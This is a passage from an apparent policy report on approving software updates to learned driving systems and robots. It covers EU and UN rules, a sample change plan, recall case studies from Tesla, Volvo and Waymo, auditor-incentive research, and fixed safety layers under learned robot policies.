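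The article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in that assessment. Planned retraining at the manufacturer, like on-board learning, should therefore not count as a substantial modification.

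The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A provider might write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" or list data sources and pass marks, as the FDA recommends. If the vague version were enough, the exception could cover almost any new release.

Carmakers cannot use Article 43(4) for their driving systems, because Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from nearly all of the Act. When the European Commission adopts certain new rules under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. Article 43 is in a different part of the Act from these requirements, so the Commission could copy its treatment of planned changes into vehicle law but does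 not have to.

The exemption depends on the product, so it does not cover every machine that runs a similar model. A warehouse robot raises separate questions under machinery law.

### Applying both designs to a driving model

Fibresolve has a much narrower task than a driving model. It gives one answer about one scan, the answer does not alter the scan, and doctors consider other evidence before treating anyone. A car's actions change what its cameras see next, and an ADS has no driver checking each decision. A set of 300 traffic situations also cannot represent city traffic as well as 300 patients can represent the people who need a lung scan.

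A plan can still specify where the training data come from, which tests a release must pass, and where the car may drive. It can also require hand-written limits on the model's commands, for example on speed and sideways acceleration. But such limits mainly prevent excessive actions, and a car that fails to brake for a cyclist doesn't exceed any limit on how hard it may brake.

In open traffic, a plan can set only statistical limits on the car's behaviour, and only for situations like those in the tests. It can limit exposure more firmly, by capping how many cars receive the release and how far they drive before someone checks the results.

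A different weakness of an AIMS is that a careful developer can still make a driving system worse. An auditor would probably have approved of how Luo and colleagues kept their test scenes separate from their retraining, but only closed-loop testing showed that one of their retrained models had become more dangerous.

An auditor could sensibly insist on closed-loop tests for every release, but that would bring back the product-specific test procedures that the Netherlands hopes to avoid. A change plan, too, would have caught the problem only if somebody had thought to include the test, so its quality depends on the authority's reviewers as well as the manufacturer.

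An AIMS covers unforeseen changes better than a plan written in advance. Suppose a new kind of electric cargo bike becomes popular and the driving model often misjudges its length. An AIMS would already cover the retraining, because it applies to whatever model the company builds next. A plan written a year earlier for ordinary bicycles might not, in which case the manufacturer would have to wait for approval while its cars kept misjudging the bikes.

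Neither Regulation 156 nor Regulation 185 has a specific procedure for authorising a plan of future changes. The work on "system updates and thresholds" in the second phase of Regulation 185 would be a natural place to add one.

### A sample change plan

The plan below shows what a manufacturer might propose. It is for an ADS approved for city streets at up to 50 km/h, in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 40 km a day. The cars brake too late for cyclists who come out of side streets. All the numbers are illustrative.

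| Subject | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model's weights so that the car brakes earlier for cyclists coming out of side streets |
| What stays the same | Model architecture, sensors, approved streets, speed cap, and hand-written limits on steering and braking; no on-board learning |
| Duration | At most six releases in 12 months, after which the plan lapses |
| Training data | Recordings from approved streets and simulated variations of them; at least half the examples come from earlier training data; the manufacturer logs every source |
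| Test scenarios | A technical service keeps them from the developers and replaces a fifth of them after each release |
| Version tested | The compressed model that cars will install, in closed loop, compared with both the current and the originally approved release |
| Cyclist test | In 3,000 scenarios, the release fixes significantly more failures than it introduces |
| Regression test | In 30,000 other scenarios, there is no new collision with a person, and other regressions affect at most 0.5% |
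| Unnecessary braking | In scenes without a hazard, hard braking does not increase and average speed falls by at most 2% |
| Track test | 60 runs with a dummy cyclist and no contact |
| Staged release | 1,000 randomly chosen cars for two weeks, then 10,000 for two weeks, then the whole fleet |
| If a test fails | The manufacturer records the failure, informs the authority and does not release the model |

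The manufacturer stops the release and restores the previous one within 24 hours if any of the following happens:

- A car injures someone after failing to brake for a person its sensors could have detected.
- Cars on the new release brake hard significantly more often than a random comparison group on the old one.
- Cars on the new release pass within one metre of cyclists significantly more often than the comparison group.

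Every car must keep the previous release in storage, and the manufacturer must show beforehand that it can restore that release remotely. Restoring it brings back the late braking for cyclists, so the plan should require cars to slow to 30 km/h near side streets with blocked views until a better release is ready. The authority would have to approve that speed limit along with the rest of the plan.

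The impact assessment would connect these tests to the risks. Earlier braking should reduce collisions with cyclists but may cause more rear-end collisions, so the regression scenarios must include following traffic. Retraining may also make the car worse at handling pedestrians, which is why the regression test is ten times as large as the cyclist test.

Some of the pass marks are deliberately strict. By the rule of three, a release with no new collisions in 30,000 representative scenarios probably has a true rate of new collisions below one in 10,000. A release with a true rate of one in 100,000 would fail this test about a quarter of the time, so the manufacturer would sometimes have to discard a good model. An authority might accept a looser limit for scraped mirrors, but probably not for collisions with people.

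People could not watch tens of thousands of simulated drives for every release, so the manufacturer might use another AI model to grade them. If so, the technical service should check a random sample by hand. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly proposes that medical device manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that an AI judge selected.

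The plan's main weakness is that it can miss failures in situations the scenarios don't include. Suppose the scenarios contain no mobility scooters, and the retrained model fails to brake for one in every 100 it meets. If each car meets a mobility scooter once every 10,000 km, the fleet will have one collision with a scooter per million kilometres on average. The first stage of the release covers 560,000 km, so there is a 57% chance that it will end without one.

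The second stage covers another 5.6 million km and would almost certainly expose the fault, but only after a car had hit someone. If the manufacturer sent the release to all 100,000 cars at once, the fleet would have about four such collisions a day.

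## Whether an audited process can vouch for its updates

SUMS certificates and the proposed AIMS rest on the assumptions that a manufacturer with sound procedures will release safe updates, and that an auditor can tell such a manufacturer from one whose procedures only look sound on paper. The best public evidence on the first assumption comes from the United States, where manufacturers have to explain faulty updates in recall reports. Evidence on the second comes mostly from other industries.

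### How US recall law makes faulty updates public

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, under federal rules known as Part 573. This applies even if the company has already fixed every car wirelessly. The report identifies the affected vehicles, describes the defect and the remedy, and gives a chronology of how the company found the problem. The manufacturer then files quarterly reports on how many vehicles have been repaired. NHTSA publishes these documents. Regulation 156 also requires detailed records, but only authorities and their auditors see them.

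The five days start only when the company decides that it has a defect, so publication can come late. In May 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 1,212 cars because they could drive into gates and chains. CBS News reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier and cited 16 such collisions. The recall covered only software older than the 7 November 2024 release, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, so the public report came about six months after the fix.

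Recall reports also cover only the updates that went wrong, so they can show how faults get past a manufacturer's checks but not what share of updates are faulty.

### Tesla's release 10.3

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software, FSD Beta 10.3, to a limited group of early users. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), one of the car's two computer chips sleeps while the parked car is watching its surroundings or waiting to be summoned. In the new release, the chips could lose communication with each other when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and sometimes calculated negative speeds for other vehicles. This could trigger false collision warnings or unnecessary braking.

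Customers began reporting the problem the next morning. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the others, it disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier release, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction, which they tested overnight and began releasing on Monday morning. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might be related to the fault, and it knew of no crashes or injuries. When Tesla first filed the recall on Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars it then counted had the corrected software.

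Tesla's faulty release could have met most of Regulation 156. Tesla knew which cars had it, and nothing in the recall report suggests that anyone tampered with it or that it failed to install. Only the requirement for "appropriate" verification and validation addresses this kind of fault. To find the fault, a tester would have had to wake a car from its low-power state and then drive it near other vehicles. Testing the neural networks on recorded video would probably have missed it, because the cause was in the communication between the chips. An auditor might have asked whether Tesla's test plan covered every power state, but the regulation does not prompt that question.

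Tesla's response went beyond what the regulation requires, since the company could restore earlier software after a successful installation. But one of its emergency measures was to disable automatic emergency braking, which new EU cars must have. This would alter an approved function, so on a strict reading of the European rules, the manufacturer might need the approval authority's agreement before taking the fastest step to protect its customers.

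A fast response also depends on the company seeing the behaviour as a fault. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" function, which let cars drive slowly through some stop-sign junctions without stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the function, the company decided to disable it only in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. The software was doing what its designers intended, so it would have passed a competent test against their specification.

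### Volvo's camera repair

In 2025 Volvo sent out a wireless update to fix rear-view cameras that sometimes showed no image. NHTSA traced a much more dangerous defect to that update. Some hybrid and electric cars could lose their brakes completely after coasting downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds with neither pedal pressed, if the driver had selected a mode that slows the car with its electric motor.

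Volvo released the faulty brake software on 25 April, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). It received the first complaint on 13 May but did not reproduce the fault until 11 June, and it warned owners the next day. In an amended report, Volvo counted 11,469 affected cars and three related accidents, with no injuries. In mid-July about 1,000 owners had still not installed the fix, and NHTSA issued an urgent public warning.

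The camera repair didn't fully work either. In December Volvo announced another recall of 413,151 cars, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025) states that cars repaired under the earlier recall also need the new remedy.

A camera repair that also changes brake software should get close attention when the manufacturer classifies it under Regulation 156. But a standard stopping test does not normally begin with 100 seconds of coasting downhill, so the cars would probably have passed even if an authority had repeated the brake tests.

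Volvo also had a certified quality management system. DNV's *Management System Certificate* (2025) covers the development and manufacture of Volvo's passenger cars under ISO 9001, and it was valid from 14 March, six weeks before the release. Volvo probably held a SUMS certificate too, because it had launched new updatable models in Europe after July 2022. The bad release limits how much reassurance either certificate can give about the next one, though it doesn't make them worthless.

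### Waymo and the school buses

A software release of 20 August 2025 introduced a regression in Waymo's cars, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users will do, and afterwards the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

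Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to send a correction outside its normal schedule, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions.

Regulation 156 requires a search for dependencies between systems, but that search could easily have missed this problem because the prediction and yielding functions belong to the same driving system. Replaying encounters with stopped school buses could have caught it if each test ran until the bus switched off its lights. The manufacturer decides when its tests end, and a test that ended when the car first stopped would have recorded a success.

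The correction seems to have removed one cause of the problem but not solved it. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have received the correction yet.

That cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car stopped correctly, then asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Waymo could have tested its driving model thoroughly and still missed this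 failure if it left the remote assistants out of the tests.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). This is encouraging, but citations may undercount illegal passes because the police do not catch them all.

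### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Another Waymo remedy failed to keep cars out of freeway construction zones. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff dealt with closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company sent out new software in June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

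*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo then filed another recall and was still working on a remedy in late November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

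The June software did not prevent such incidents, and outsiders cannot tell whether it made them rarer without knowing the distance driven on freeways in each period. Under Regulation 156, Waymo would have needed a record confirming that the software had passed verification and validation, and it could probably have written one truthfully.

When its software could not handle a situation, Waymo had the more dependable option of keeping its cars away. On 20 April, one of its cars slowed for flood water on a 40 mph road but kept going. The same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to avoid fast roads that might flood, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An authority can check a restriction like this much more easily than a retrained model, but NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe the permanent remedy.

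The chronologies also show how long faults can stay hidden:

| Release | First known report or event | Correction begins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tesla, 23 October 2021 | 1 day | 2 days |
| Volvo, 25 April 2025 | 18 days | 52 days |
| Waymo, 20 August 2025 | 33 days | 77 days |

The comparison is rough, because Waymo's release reached most cars only in mid-September and some faults appear more often than others. But an auditor would learn more about a manufacturer's process from such figures than from an organisation chart and a sample record with dummy data.

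### When the audited company pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Many industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

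The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system with several changes:

- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who were allocated at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

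Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had often reported values just below the limit. Under the reformed system, they were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

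Technical services have a similar conflict of interest. A carmaker usually chooses and pays the service that tests its vehicles, and can also choose which country's authority to apply to. A strict service may lose customers to a lenient one. But a gap as large as the one between 7% and 59% probably doesn't exist here, because authorities issue the certificates themselves and can remove a lenient service. A large testing company also has a reputation to protect with many other clients.

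Leniency is harder to detect in a software audit than in a pollution audit. A second team can expose a false smoke reading by measuring the chimney again, but whether a validation process was "appropriate" is a judgement that no measurement can check.

Repeat checks would still be possible if they focused on individual updates. The authority could randomly select updates that a manufacturer had sent without seeking approval, and ask a second technical service to classify and test them again. If 5% of the manufacturer's decisions were wrong, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance. The second service would also have to recognise the mistake. The Gujarat trial tested repeat checks together with other reforms, so its results do not show how well repeat checks would work alone.

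Factory audits provide similar evidence. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers to multinational companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and when the same auditor had visited the factory before. The study was not an experiment, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply have fewer violations. Still, the result for repeat visits is a reason to rotate the people who audit a carmaker.

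### What certified companies do better

Studies of certified management systems are more favourable, though they rarely measure product safety. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and they grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that among more than 3,000 US facilities, those certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, complied better with pollution law.

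Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, so these comparisons can overstate its effect, even though both studies tried to correct for this. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared certified facilities with each other. Facilities that put ISO 14001 into daily practice had better environmental performance than those that implemented it superficially. Both kinds had passed an audit, so a customer or regulator could not tell from the certificate alone which kind a facility was.

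SUMS audits may be better because they cover a narrower subject and an authority is responsible for them. There seems to be no published study of whether manufacturers with SUMS certificates release fewer faulty updates. Researchers would have trouble finding a comparison group, since nearly every large carmaker selling in Europe now needs a certificate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. It relied heavily on such employees when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

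The US House transport committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX and published its *Final Committee Report* in 2020. Boeing had first designed MCAS, part of the aircraft's flight-control software, for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The FAA received information about the change in fragments, and key officials did not understand how powerful the software had become. In effect, the FAA had assessed an earlier version of MCAS than the one Boeing delivered.

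The committee also found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They preferred to describe it as an addition to an existing function. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did work for the FAA reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

A carmaker has much the same incentive when it classifies an update, and in some ways it has more freedom than Boeing had. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had formal duties to the agency, which could take back any task it had delegated, while the engineers who classify a car update work only for the manufacturer. But the authority or its technical service audits a carmaker's process from outside, whereas the FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own staff.

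### The case for process approval

The 737 MAX only partly supports the case for more product testing, because the aircraft also went through years of tests and flights before certification. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only while it ran. A brake test would probably have missed the Volvo fault. Even a perfect test covers only one release, whereas an audit can examine how quickly the company will find and correct faults in later ones.

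Testing every release would also delay safety fixes. Waymo's cars received 12 citations over 51 days. At that rate, waiting another month for approval would have led to about seven more, if the fix removed their cause. If an authority had spent a week reviewing Tesla's fix in 2021, some customers would have gone without automatic emergency braking for that week.

An authority could let manufacturers release urgent fixes before it reviews them. But Volvo's camera repair was a safety fix, and it disabled the brakes. A sensible exception would therefore still require manufacturers to run a fixed set of regression tests and update a limited group of cars first, even if the authority saw the results only later.

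Defenders of process approval can reasonably reply that authorities can combine audits with spot tests, monitoring and the power to withdraw a certificate. An authority could, for example, take a customer's car without warning and run scenarios that the manufacturer has never seen. EU law already requires each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. A country that registers 400,000 vehicles a year must therefore make at least ten checks, and at least a fifth of them must concern emissions. Ten checks are far too few to cover every release of every model, though an authority could concentrate on retrained driving systems.

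Withdrawal is the least tested of these safeguards, and no authority appears to have publicly withdrawn a SUMS certificate. There is no public register of certificates, so some authorities may have withdrawn them privately or used the threat of withdrawal to make manufacturers correct their procedures. But a penalty that nobody has seen used is probably a weak deterrent. Withdrawal is also drastic, because a company that lost its certificate over one driving model could not get Regulation 156 approval for any new vehicle type.

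California's freeway ban was more proportionate, because Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets. Regulation 156 does not expressly provide for such a partial restriction. If it did, an authority could leave the certificate in force for ordinary updates but require the manufacturer to submit every retrained driving model for approval until its releases improved.

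## Applying the approach to robots off the road

California could bar Waymo from freeways because the company needs the state's permission to operate there, but a warehouse robot needs no such permission. In the EU, the robot's maker usually declares on its own responsibility that the robot is safe. The maker can later retrain the picking policy and send it to every customer without a certificate for its update process. A robot maker could copy most SUMS procedures voluntarily, but an official certificate would also require an authority to issue it and an approval that depends on it.

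### What a certificate would depend on

Regulation 156 relies on institutions that countries built up around cars over many decades. Most robots lack them:

| | Road vehicle | Warehouse robot in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | An authority approves each type | The maker usually signs its own declaration |
| Responsible company | One manufacturer holds the approval | Several companies may each supply a part |
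| Registration | Each country registers individual vehicles | No public register |
| Reading software versions | Standard diagnostic socket | No common socket or format |
| Shared tests | UN regulations describe tests that all authorities use | No official scenarios for learned policies |
| Accident reporting | Police records, recalls and, under Regulation 185, reports to the authority | Workplace injury reports that rarely identify the software |

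The lack of type approval for robots is probably the biggest obstacle. A carmaker without a SUMS certificate cannot get approval for a new vehicle type under Regulation 156, whereas a robot maker without one would lose nothing unless its customers insisted on one.

It is also unclear which company should hold the certificate. An industrial arm sold alone usually counts as "partly completed machinery", because it cannot yet do a specific job. An integrator adds a gripper, cameras and fencing, then signs the declaration for the finished installation. A different company may supply the policy, and the warehouse operator may retrain it on its own goods. The integrator might never hear that the weights have changed. It would make most sense for the company that decides to release new weights to hold the certificate, and for contracts to oblige the others to give it the information it needs.

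EU countries must send the Commission data on machinery accidents only every five years, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose changes to the list of machines that need stricter assessment. A maker that updates its robots' control policy every month would release 60 versions between reports.

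Some machines will soon need type approval to drive on public roads. Regulation (EU) 2025/14 covers mobile machinery designed to do work rather than carry people or goods, and the Commission has until 29 January 2027 to adopt technical rules on matters such as braking and steering. These rules concern how a machine travels on the road, so they will not help an authority judge how a robot picks parcels.

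### Who assesses a learning robot

The European Union's main law on robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes motor vehicles and many household appliances, so some home robots will come under other product laws.

The maker must assess the robot's risks, design it to meet a list of health and safety requirements, and keep a technical file. For most machines, the maker may then declare conformity without an outside check. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, must assess certain categories. One category is safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Another is machinery with such systems built in, although the notified body then assesses only those systems.

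A policy that only chooses how to grasp a parcel does not perform a safety function, so its maker can assess it without a third party. A vision model that stops the arm when it detects a person does perform one, but it is harder to decide whether the model is also "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed between releases. In the ordinary sense of the word, such a model does not evolve. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broader interpretation, in which a model trained before deployment can still qualify if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that learning. Certification companies would gain work from this interpretation, but it could still be correct.

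Official guidance has not settled the question and will not be binding in any case. The Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed guidance on control systems and protection against tampering on 5 November 2026, but the text on AI safety functions still lacked full agreement in October, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The issue may have seemed less pressing at the group's April 2025 meeting, because the representative of the European standards bodies thought few machines used AI-based safety systems.

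A maker that needs a notified body can choose type-examination, in which the body examines the design and a specimen. The certificate lasts at most five years. The maker must report every modification that may affect conformity, and each needs additional approval, much like an extension of a vehicle's type approval.

Full quality assurance is the closest thing to a SUMS certificate. The notified body audits the maker's system for designing, manufacturing and testing its machines, and the audit includes a visit to the maker's premises. At least one auditor must have experience with the technology concerned. The notified body may also visit unannounced and test products. Regulation 156 has no equally explicit rule on unannounced product tests.

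However, this audit covers design and production rather than the delivery of updates. It does not specifically require the maker to identify the robots due for a release, check that the update is compatible with them, or recover from a failed installation. A notified body could examine these things as part of the maker's quality system, but the law does not prompt it to.

### When an update counts as a substantial modification

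A substantial modification is a physical or digital change, made after sale, that requires a new conformity assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

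Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations, except private individuals who modify machines for their own use. If a warehouse operator retrained a robot's policy and the change created a hazard that required a new interlocked gate, the operator could legally become the robot's manufacturer.

Many risky updates would fall outside this definition. Suppose a retrained policy makes a robot drop parcels twice as often, and the maker responds by telling workers to stand further back. The update has increased the risk, but it is probably not a substantial modification because nobody has added a guard or strengthened the machine. The maker would still have to correct the robot if it no longer met the safety requirements.

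The exception for planned changes could also be very wide, because the definition does not specify when the manufacturer must have planned a change or how precisely it must have described the change. A manufacturer might argue that it planned every update it sent. On a stricter reading, the exception would cover only changes included in the manufacturer's original risk assessment, an approach similar to the predetermined change plans used for medical devices. This reading seems more sensible, since otherwise the definition would hardly ever apply to a manufacturer's own updates.

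### Version logs and limits on learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation is more explicit than Regulation 156 about changes a machine makes to itself. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A robot may therefore learn during a shift which grips hold best, but not to ignore a safety scanner that keeps interrupting its work.

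Self-evolving control systems must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The machine must be correctable at all times, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. These rules allow on-board learning without requiring the manufacturer to package each change as a release.

Two kinds of record would help after an accident. The machine must keep a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale, covering five years from each upload. For self-evolving systems, data on safety-related decisions made by software must remain available for one year. Both records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured worker could not demand them under these provisions.

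The machine must also be able to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, "at all times in an easily accessible form". An RXSWIN serves a similar purpose, but the name or number identifying the machine's software need not correspond to any approval, and each maker can choose how to display it.

Authorities can ask for source code or programming logic if they need it to check conformity. The regulation defines source code as software written so that humans can understand it, and a file of several billion weights hardly fits that definition. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must, where appropriate, describe the data, development, testing and validation. An inspector would probably learn more from that description than from the weights.

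### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, gave machinery much the same status under the AI Act as motor vehicles. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems therefore do not apply to machinery directly, including Article 43(4), the exception for planned changes in systems that keep learning. The amendment did not alter the Machinery Regulation's rules on substantial modification, notified bodies or version logs.

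The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Act's article on quality management includes procedures for managing modifications, so the new requirements could give robot makers something much closer to a SUMS.

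These requirements will cover only high-risk AI. An AI system qualifies only if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the amendment, give the example of a safety component that detects people in a robot cell using vision and triggers a safe stop. A system without a protective purpose can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A control policy that might cause a robot to drop heavy boxes on workers could meet that test. But if the robot doesn't need assessment by a notified body, the policy would not be high-risk, and its maker could avoid the new duties on monitoring and incident reporting.

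Industry welcomed the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer will save up to €600,000 in the first year because it no longer has to go through two conformity assessments. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly performs functions once left to mechanical safeguards or human judgement, and that people can die when it fails. The new machinery requirements are due on the same date that the AI Act's rules for AI in products start to apply, so the change should not leave a gap if the Commission is on time. Whether workers are as well protected will depend on text that the Commission has yet to adopt.

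The Cyber Resilience Act covers security updates for most connected products, including robots, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and generally provide security updates free of charge and without delay. It must tell users about these updates and, where technically feasible, provide them separately from updates that change functions. With separate updates, a warehouse whose robots run learned policies could fix a security flaw without accepting new weights that change how the robots move.

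The Act also has its own definition of substantial modification, based on cyber security and intended purpose, so an update could be substantial under one law and not the other. Neither law requires the maker to show that a retrained policy picks as safely as the one it replaces.

### What robot safety standards cover

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and is mainly for its manufacturer, while part 2 covers complete applications and is mainly for integrators. The new editions clarify the requirements for safety functions, add cyber security, and incorporate earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. They treat collaboration as a property of the application rather than the robot, which is sensible because an otherwise safe arm can become dangerous when fitted with a sharp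 tool.

The standard helps a maker set limits on speed, force and distance. It provides neither a procedure for comparing two releases of a learned policy nor a shared set of picking tests.

Following a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only after the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. In April 2025, the machinery expert group heard that copyright issues were still complicating the citation of standards shared with ISO. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that until suitable standards are available, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Manufacturers can use EN 50742 to protect safety functions against outside interference, and IBF Solutions describes it as specifying the Machinery Regulation's requirements for this.

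Robots that must balance, such as humanoids, need different rules. An ordinary robot arm usually becomes safer when someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone nearby. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so a humanoid may have to crouch before it switches off. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that rely on active control to stay upright.

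If a robot uses a learned policy to balance, it also relies on that policy when it stops. Retraining the policy to climb stairs could change how the robot crouches in an emergency, so the maker would have to repeat the stopping tests even if it hadn't changed the emergency button or its circuit.

### A fixed safety layer under a changing policy

For many robots, engineers can avoid much of the approval problem by dividing the software in two. The learned policy generates movements, and a separate hand-written layer checks each one against fixed limits, slowing or stopping the robot if the movement is too fast, too forceful or too close to a person. This layer should run on its own safety-rated hardware with its own sensors, and policy updates should be unable to change it. A notified body or other independent assessor can then examine the layer once, even if the policy changes every week.

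The separation limit shows how this works. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at speed v_h while the arm moves towards the person at v_r. The system takes t_r seconds to react and the brakes then take t_b seconds to stop the arm. If the arm slows at a constant rate, the layer must begin to react when the distance between them is at least

S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + ½v_r t_b

With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, an arm speed of 1.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.3 seconds, S is about 1.02 metres. The maker might set the limit at 1.2 metres to allow for sensor error. The formula does not depend on why the arm is moving, so the limit holds for any policy, including one the maker has not trained yet.

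The approach works better for a robot arm than for a car, because stopping an arm is nearly always safe, while a car that stops in every uncertain situation may be hit from behind. It also fits the Machinery Regulation, because a maker that leaves all safety functions to software built without machine learning can generally avoid having a notified body assess the learned policy.

The fixed layer still relies on assumptions about the robot and its load. If a heavier load raised the braking time to 0.45 seconds, S would be about 1.37 metres. The layer's limit would then be too short, even though nobody had changed the layer, and the arm could hit someone before it stopped. The maker can prevent this by setting the limit for the heaviest load the arm can lift, or by having the layer weigh each load and adjust the speed.

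Limits on movement are of little use when the harm comes from the task itself. A care robot can hand someone the wrong medicine while staying within its limits on speed, force and distance, so the safety layer would record no violation. If the robot's policy selected the wrong packet once in 10,000 deliveries, and 1,000 patients each received ten deliveries a day, one patient a day on average would get the wrong medicine.

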